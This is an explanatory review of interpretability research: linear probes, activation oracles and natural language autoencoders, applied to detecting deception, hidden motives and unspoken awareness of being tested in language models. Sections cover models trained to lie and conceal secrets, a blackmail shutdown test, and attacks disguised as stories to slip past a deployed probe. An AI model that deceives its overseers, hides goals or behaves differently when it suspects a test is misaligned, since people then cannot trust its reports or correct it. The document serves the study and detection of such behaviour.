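| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could memorise almost anything. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

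*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by contrast, criticises these control tasks for having little in common with language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. This makes selectivity a poor measure of exactly how much grammatical information a model encodes, though it still helps identify probes that can fit anything.

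Newer control tasks target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a written chain of thought will produce the right answer when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To check for this, the paper also trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. It compares the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.263 in a Qwen 2.5 model and 0.284 in a Llama 3.1 model.

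### Othello-GPT and the wrong question

Low probe scores are as easy to misread as high ones. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on move lists from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. The model did not receive the board or the rules, but its top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. It did almost as well on games that began with an opening move missing from its training data, so it hadn't just memorised games.

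Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% error on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but never below 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

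Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by color. Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, compared with 75% with black and white.

To see why the wording matters, let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, just as no weighted sum in the earlier three-number example could show whether two numbers were equal. The nonlinear probe succeeded because its hidden layer can compute the product. The 75% is about what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed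 the colour of every disc, since on average about half the squares hold a disc.

Some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, so the new question fits the way the model computes. Intervening along the new directions also changed the model's moves as expected. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further evidence that larger models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, learn the board.

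Li and colleagues' linear probes therefore failed because of the labels they were trained on. Othello's rules suggest only a few ways to describe a disc, and someone eventually tried the right one. No such rules suggest how to describe a concept like deception, so a probe's failure to find it is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Checking what the labels go with

A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than the chosen concept. If the positive texts share words or a format that the negative ones lack, the activations will contain that difference too. One check is to train an ordinary text classifier on the same texts and labels, without the activations, and see how well it does.

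Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran this check on probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Earlier studies had scored such probes on 400 texts labelled as tests or ordinary use. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993 on these texts. The tests were multiple-choice questions, so the word "choice" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated a real request.

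Noël also used the same prompts and method to build directions that contained no information about testing. The difference of means over matched pairs of prompts is the average of the differences within the pairs, and Noël reversed a random selection of those differences before averaging. The resulting directions reached 70–116% of the scores one study had published for four Qwen2.5 models. The scoring rule helps explain this, because it takes the best result over all layers and scores a direction that ranks the texts backwards as highly as one that ranks them correctly.

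The wording of the training prompts also affected the probe's direction. Noël combined six descriptions of a test with six descriptions of ordinary use, and used each of the 36 pairs with the same tasks. Directions from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Whether larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more or less aware of tests than smaller ones depended on the pair. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine pairs, but current studies use one.

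These results are about the scores and don't show that models fail to recognise tests. Anthropic's test-awareness direction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate support, because subtracting it changed the model's behaviour.

Researchers can also trace a probe's score back through the network. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for two small models in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce a block's output from a few active features. This let them follow each feature's contribution to the score.

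In Gemma-2-2B, the toxicity score rose most sharply at layer 22 and the truthfulness score at layer 14. Much of the toxicity score was already predictable from two features in the first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for swear words and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detected reviews in general. The features behind the truthfulness score included one for the names of cities and countries and another for the style of news reports. Both would help on a dataset full of statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", but have little to do with truth elsewhere.

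### Probes for deception

These weaknesses matter a great deal for lie detection because researchers have few, if any, confirmed examples of a capable model lying to protect a hidden goal. They have to train the probe on substitute examples and hope that it transfers to real cases.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried a very simple substitute. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

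1. Take a factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Present it as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Record the activations at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't use the truth of the finished statement.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model received.

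The method scores a new reply by averaging the probe's output over its tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on much more complex cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. They also reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work at AISI and found a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from single-token scores instead of averages over whole replies. When they corrected it, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

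The probe did worse on a wider range of lies. Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and found a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. On one dataset, in which the model is pressured to contradict facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, so honest replies tended to score as more deceptive than lies. When they instead trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. The activations nearly always contained something that separated lies from honest replies, but it differed between datasets, and some of it may have been wording.

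They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores and the layer for 2.7%, although they compared only three layers. The share for instructions was almost the same in Llama 3.3 70B. This agrees with Noël's finding that the prompts largely determine the direction. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the worst dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they chose after seeing the results. They recommend separate probes for specific kinds of deception, which seems sensible if developers know which kind to expect.

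Probes for truth have similar problems. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated, for example from "The sky is green" to "The sky is not blue". The factuality probe that reversed during a conversation about consciousness is another example. Even a truth direction that passed every such test might not be a belief.

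A fair test therefore has to hold out whole kinds of lies, not only individual examples. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on lies the model was told to tell, then tests them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose.

Cooney and colleagues made the test harder by training models to lie. They built 13 versions of two Qwen models, each trained to conceal something. One version treats the user as a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning shows that it knows. This evidence matters because a model trained to say false things may have come to believe them, in which case it isn't lying.

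Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a probe flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies the models were told to tell to 0.52 on lies they were trained to tell, where guessing gives 0.50. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The trained lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, so part of the problem was that a threshold set on ordinary replies was no longer suitable. Cooney and colleagues' own probe reads the activation at the model's yes or no answer to "did you lie?", and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

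Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, lies that the models had been told to tell were easier to detect in more capable models. Nobody knows yet whether this also holds for lies that models have been trained to tell.

A language model that read the transcript, including the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars without using any activations. That comparison favors the language model, because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie. The research group EleutherAI also reports, from its own tests of deception detectors, that judges reading only text did much better than it expected, while probes worked fairly well in single scenarios but became unreliable outside them.

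Some of the disappointing results may come from bad labels. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answers in a widely used dataset of lies and honest replies. Its judgments differed from the labels for 34% of the replies labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest.

### Probes in a deployed model

Probes have been more successful at detecting harmful requests, which experts can label directly. Google has put them into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe the research behind this deployment in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They aimed to catch requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, many of which contained over 900,000 tokens of code.

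| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Nonlinear probe, highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Nonlinear probe, highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed almost every long attack because averaging over all the tokens dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 and 900,000 tokens of code score 0, the average is about 0.0006. Using only the highest scores makes false positives more likely, because a long prompt has more tokens that could score high by mistake. The ten-token windows are a compromise between these two methods, and they let Kramár and colleagues avoid training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much.

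The window probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model judge, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty was large. Disguised attacks remained a serious problem. When another model rewrote the attacks as innocent-looking stories, the window probe missed 42.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

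### When the behaviour is rare

Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. Rarity makes even an excellent probe hard to use. Let p be the share of cases with the behaviour, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a probe detects 99% of lies, has a false alarm rate of 1%, and monitors a model that lies in 1 case in 10,000. A million cases contain 100 lies, and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest cases, which is 9,999 false alarms. About 1% of the 10,098 alarms are therefore correct. The probe's balanced accuracy is 0.99, so the usual scores don't show this problem. With the Apollo probe's corrected detection rate of 73.2%, about 0.7% of alarms would be correct.

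An alarm still raises the chance of a lie from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which helps reviewers decide where to look. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first probe's. But two probes trained on the same texts are likely to make the same mistakes, so a judge that reads the transcript is a better second check.

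Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would also make about half the alarms correct. But such a probe would produce, on average, only one false alarm per 10,000 ordinary texts, so developers would need far more texts than that to measure the rate accurately. They would also need to be careful about using the alarms to train the model, because this can change how the model represents a behaviour without removing the behaviour, which makes the probe less trustworthy.

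## Having a language model describe the activation

A linear probe needs new labelled examples for each new question, and a lens can only list tokens. A language model that accepts an activation as part of its input could answer many questions about it. It could also describe the activation in full sentences, such as "the user is probably a native Russian speaker", which no single token can express.

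### A vector in the place of a word

After the embedding step, a transformer works only with vectors, so we can write a prompt that contains a placeholder token and replace the placeholder's embedding with an activation from another run. If the prompt continues with a question such as "Which animal is this?", later positions can attend to the inserted vector as they would to a word. We call the model that produced the activation the target and the model that answers the describer. They are usually two copies of the same model.

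Patchscopes, a method from 2024, has a language model describe an activation without training it for the task. It inserts one token's activation into a chosen layer of the describer (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). If the describer comes from a different model family than the model being studied, experimenters first have to fit a map between the two models' activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained describer writes nonsense when a later layer's activation is inserted among its token embeddings, because it never received such input in training.

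LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the describer. It uses generated conversations in which the target follows an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, along with questions and known answers about that instruction. The describer receives the target's activations without the text and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?".

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training and called the resulting models activation oracles. Their oracles learned from about a million examples of three tasks:

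- Answer the LatentQA questions.
- Answer yes or no to questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive, using activations from near its end.
- Predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations. Any text can supply examples of this task, without labels.

An oracle doesn't replace the embedding. It adds the activation to its own residual stream after its second layer:

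h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's vector at the placeholder and v is the target's activation. The formula rescales v to the length of h, keeping its direction, and adds the result to h. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the oracle continues with (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Because of this rescaling, the same oracle can read vectors of very different sizes, including differences between two activations.

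The main tests used targets that had learned something the oracle hadn't. In the Taboo test, experimenters fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. An oracle trained only on the ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat the best other method on three of the four auditing tasks. They did worse on invented biographies. Given only a fictional person's name, oracles for open models recovered facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, although the targets answered over 80% of such questions correctly.

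### Checking a description by reversing it

Nobody has an answer key for what a model is thinking, which limits the questions an oracle can learn from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues get around this by turning each description back into an activation. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target:

- The verbaliser receives an activation in the place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
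- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. It uses the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation, followed by a learned linear map and constant.

The loss is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over many activations:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation scaled to length 1, z is the description, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. If h = (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If always guessing the average activation gave an error of 0.4, the autoencoder would explain 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 80% of the variance.

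In the first of two training stages, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. However, the verbaliser has been trained on another model's guesses about what activations contain, and the style of those summaries persists through the rest of training.

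The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the lowest reconstruction error more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its earlier style. By the end, the autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance.

The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. If the verbaliser wrote "banana" for every spider and the reconstructor turned "banana" into the spider direction, the loss would be just as low as with "spider". The warm start and the penalty make this less likely. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved.

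### Tests of the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested autoencoders for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. These tests are useful for comparing autoencoders, but a model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

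To look for hidden codes, the team paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. The explained variance fell only a little, and the drop didn't grow with training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact phrasing or order. But a code that relies on a particular word, such as "banana", could go undetected because a paraphrase would keep the word.

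*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in small autoencoders trained on artificial stories whose content was fully known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. To expose the codes, Dingeto gave the same descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The paraphrase tests don't rule out similar codes in Claude's autoencoders.

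Another test is to edit the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". But when they replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme didn't change.

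The added vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoids. The team used a system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) that offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and again added the difference, which produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The original tendency to give even numbers is fragile, though, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

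The descriptions also led the researchers to a finding they could check directly. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but not the replies.

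### Suspicions the model doesn't mention

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model's input shows that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the description of one of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such readings changed when they should. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the results. The method found awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions,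 in which the model never voiced a suspicion. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%. Readings rose when the team added a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. They also tended to fall when the team made the prompts more realistic.

The percentages are hard to interpret because a transcript counts if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count. Random mistakes are probably rarer than that, because the figure for ordinary conversations is low. Benchmarks could still cause systematic mistakes, because a verbaliser that recognises the format of SWE-bench might mention it even if the target hadn't noticed it. More realistic prompts would remove that cue for both models. The steering result is less open to this objection, but it mainly shows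 that the verbaliser can report the direction when researchers add it.

The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness of being tested less often than the model mentioned it in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend comparing readings across situations rather than treating 20% as the share of cases in which the model believes it is being tested.

### Reading the activation or rebuilding the prompt

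A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that an activation almost always identifies its prompt. The model describing the activation might therefore recover the prompt and infer everything else itself, which researchers call text inversion. Its answers could all be correct without showing anything about how the target model processed the prompt.

Li and colleagues tested whether describers need the activations to answer questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA describer scored 0.64 on average and Patchscopes scored 0.38. The same model also scored 0.64 when it was given the text instead of activations. The team then trained a model to rebuild prompts from activations. Answers based on the rebuilt prompts were about as good as the LatentQA describer's on most tasks. In another experiment, the describer had knowledge that the target lacked, and it used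 that knowledge to fill in answers.

The Taboo test is a better check of whether a describer reads the activation. The secret word isn't in the prompt, so the describer can't find it by reconstructing the prompt, and the describer never learned which word the target was hiding. But experimenters trained the secret into the target, so it may be easier or harder to read than something a model learns in ordinary training.

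Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for naturally occurring cases. They asked Qwen3-8B about a writer's age or native language, or about when a book was written. They gave the model either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight activations from that text. The model answered more accurately from the descriptions with almost every phrasing of the questions.

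So the descriptions contained information that Qwen didn't give when asked about the text. The source of that information is less clear, because the verbaliser is a trained copy of Qwen and may have inferred it itself. The advantage may also be limited to weaker models, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

The same ambiguity affects an auditing test in which an AI agent investigated a model with a hidden motive. The agent had no access to the training data that had caused the motive. According to Anthropic, it found the motive 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained traces of that data, and the clue could have come from those weights instead of the activation. That may not matter to an auditor, but it matters more if someone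 cites the result as evidence about a particular activation.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that a successful reconstruction shows that the text is sufficient to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation faithfully. Similarly, a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents. The objection is right about the loss, which is why the editing experiments and the faulty training data are stronger evidence than a high reconstruction score.

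### Themes and details

Some descriptions contain made-up details about the prompt, which researchers call confabulations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the text was "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names it offered were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

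Lek and colleagues had a language model split the descriptions from four released autoencoders into separate claims and check each against the source text. The text contradicted or didn't support 76–93% of them. This overstates how much was invented, because the checker saw only the text and would count a correct report of an unspoken suspicion as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative. Another model used them to classify the texts with 79–86% accuracy and to pick the true continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time.

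It is unclear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

An example from Lek and colleagues shows that the loss can fail to reward an accurate description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the remaining two average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the expected error stays at 2. The team's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to remove noise added to the activation, a task where ruling out candidates does help. In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information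 while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

False details can also survive because the reconstructor hardly uses details. Dingeto changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. Only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction, which depended much more on the general topic. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test often missed information known to be in the activation.

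Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest reading the descriptions for themes. They found that claims about themes were more often true than claims about details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that didn't appear in the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable, though the repetition is not independent confirmation, since neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbaliser describes them all. The team could check these rules only for claims about the text, and the rules may not hold for claims about the model's thoughts.

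Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for statements that a judge could verify. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague. Even the brief use made the autoencoder worse at naming concepts they had injected into the activations. Rewarding agreement with the text may train a verbaliser to leave out anything else, including the unstated concepts that auditors most want to find.

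Their results also show that a lower loss doesn't always mean a more useful description. Scores for naming the method behind an unwritten calculation and for identifying a book's period rose early in training, then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

The method is also limited by the compute it needs. Describing one activation takes hundreds of tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over many tokens to save compute. Averaging helped detect fabricated answers, which leave signs over a long passage, but it made secret words harder to find because they were readable mainly at the start of the reply.

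### How far to trust an oracle

Activation oracles also confabulate, and leading questions can make this worse. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented and vague answers in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. An oracle trained on such questions gains less from reconstructing that text.

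The team also released AObench, a set of tests designed to account for text inversion. One test checks whether the oracle gives different answers for activations taken from identical tokens that follow different passages. On a scale where 0 is chance, the new questions raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes, including using activations from several layers, raised it to 0.435.

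Text inversion remains a concern. In an early comparison, a model trained to answer from the preceding text did about as well as an oracle, though the team doesn't regard this as strong evidence. Oracles trained for a single narrow question matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Oracles are more useful for open questions, such as why a model is about to change its line of reasoning. Given the last 50 activations, an oracle explained these changes better than Qwen3-8B did from the full text.

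Users also need to know when to believe an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways to measure confidence on the Taboo task. The table gives the AUROC for each measure, which is how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Target model | Correct, free answer | Correct, choice of 20 words | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement over 20 samples | AUROC, choice of 20 words |
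|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence is useless. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time. Scoring a list of candidate words works best, partly because it excludes generic answers such as "secret" and "password". But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list, so the best guide to whether an answer is correct is agreement between repeated answers. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but they discarded four-fifths of the cases.

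Agreement won't reveal an error that the oracle makes consistently. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found such errors by training oracles on the activations of Taboo models, each of which hides a secret word such as "leaf". Oracles recovered the secret of the model they were trained on only 35% of the time. Oracles trained on Taboo models with other secrets recovered it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on the original model did so 94% of the time. Each Taboo model's secret was in the background throughout its oracle's training, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it.

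Information about the word had entered the oracle but didn't reach its answer. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word far more often than chance, and the oracle named it more readily when the experimenters removed the effects of training from its middle layers. The study covers five words and one model, so nobody knows how common such blind spots are. Comparing an oracle with one trained on the original model is a sensible precaution.

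Different describers can also emphasise different things. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares an oracle's answer to a general request with an autoencoder's description of the same activation, and reports that the two shared only a minority of their concepts. Monitors that read the oracle's answer were somewhat worse at identifying the true account of the model's state.

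### A model that marks its suspicions

A direct test of unspoken evaluation awareness needs a record of which prompts the model took for tests. To provide one, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. The sign appeared in almost every answer to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in about 15% of ordinary conversations. When they stated in the system prompt that the model was not in an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried this on.

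The team then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it, using tools built on the original Qwen model. They asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The best version of this question had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four sets of prompts. The best linear probe reached 0.661 and the best Jacobian lens reading 0.717. These figures are probably optimistic because they are the highest of many attempts. On one of the four sets, none of the three methods did clearly better than chance.

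The sign is an imperfect label because it is more closely tied to exam-like questions than to suspicions about a user's intentions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in only 5% of answers, although the original model had voiced suspicions about the purpose of 14% of the requests. The model may also recognise a test only after the point where a tool reads its activations. Even so, exam-style questions should be among the easiest tests to recognise, and the tools still did poorly. Donnelly and colleagues didn't try natural language autoencoders, so Anthropic's readings of unspoken awareness haven't yet been tested this way.

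## Whether the model uses what is read

A description of an activation can be correct even if the model doesn't use the concept described. To find out whether it does, researchers change the concept's representation during a run, let the model finish, and check whether the output changes.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let v be a unit vector for a concept. The simplest intervention, steering, adds an amount a of the concept to the activation:

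h′ = h + a v

Ablation removes the concept by subtracting the activation's projection onto v:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

A coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. Because concept directions usually overlap, two separate dot products would count the shared part twice. The method instead finds the amounts c₁ and c₂ for which c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ comes as close as possible to h, and then exchanges them:

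h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁) v₁ + (c₁ − c₂) v₂

Suppose "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation h is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The activation contains three units of "spider" and one of "ant", although its dot product with "spider" is 3.6. Swapping the two amounts gives one unit of "spider" and three of "ant", so the activation becomes (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third number stays the same because the third axis is perpendicular to both concepts. Multiplying the whole change by 2 makes the swap stronger.

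If the model uses "spider" to count legs, this swap should change its answer to "6", and an equally large change in an unrelated direction should affect the answer much less. If the answer stays at "8", that is evidence against such use, but it is less conclusive because the model may keep a second copy of the concept elsewhere, or the vector may capture only part of it.

### Swapping a hidden step

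*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a large set of such experiments with J-lens vectors, the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to tokens. In the spider prompt, the researchers swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector at every token position, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

A swap can also change the model's plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens had listed "fight" before the second line began. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the vector influenced more than the word it represents.

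In another prompt, the model was told whether its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and then had to choose A or B. The J-lens listed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case, and swapping the two plans reversed the model's choice in both cases. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda finds no good alternative explanation for this result.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a broader test on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each hidden step with a random alternative from the same category. A swap counted as a success if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top answer. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often.

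These swaps could work for the wrong reason if the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6". To check, the team also swapped the answers and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier. If they had worked only by inserting part of the answer, both kinds should have worked at the same depth.

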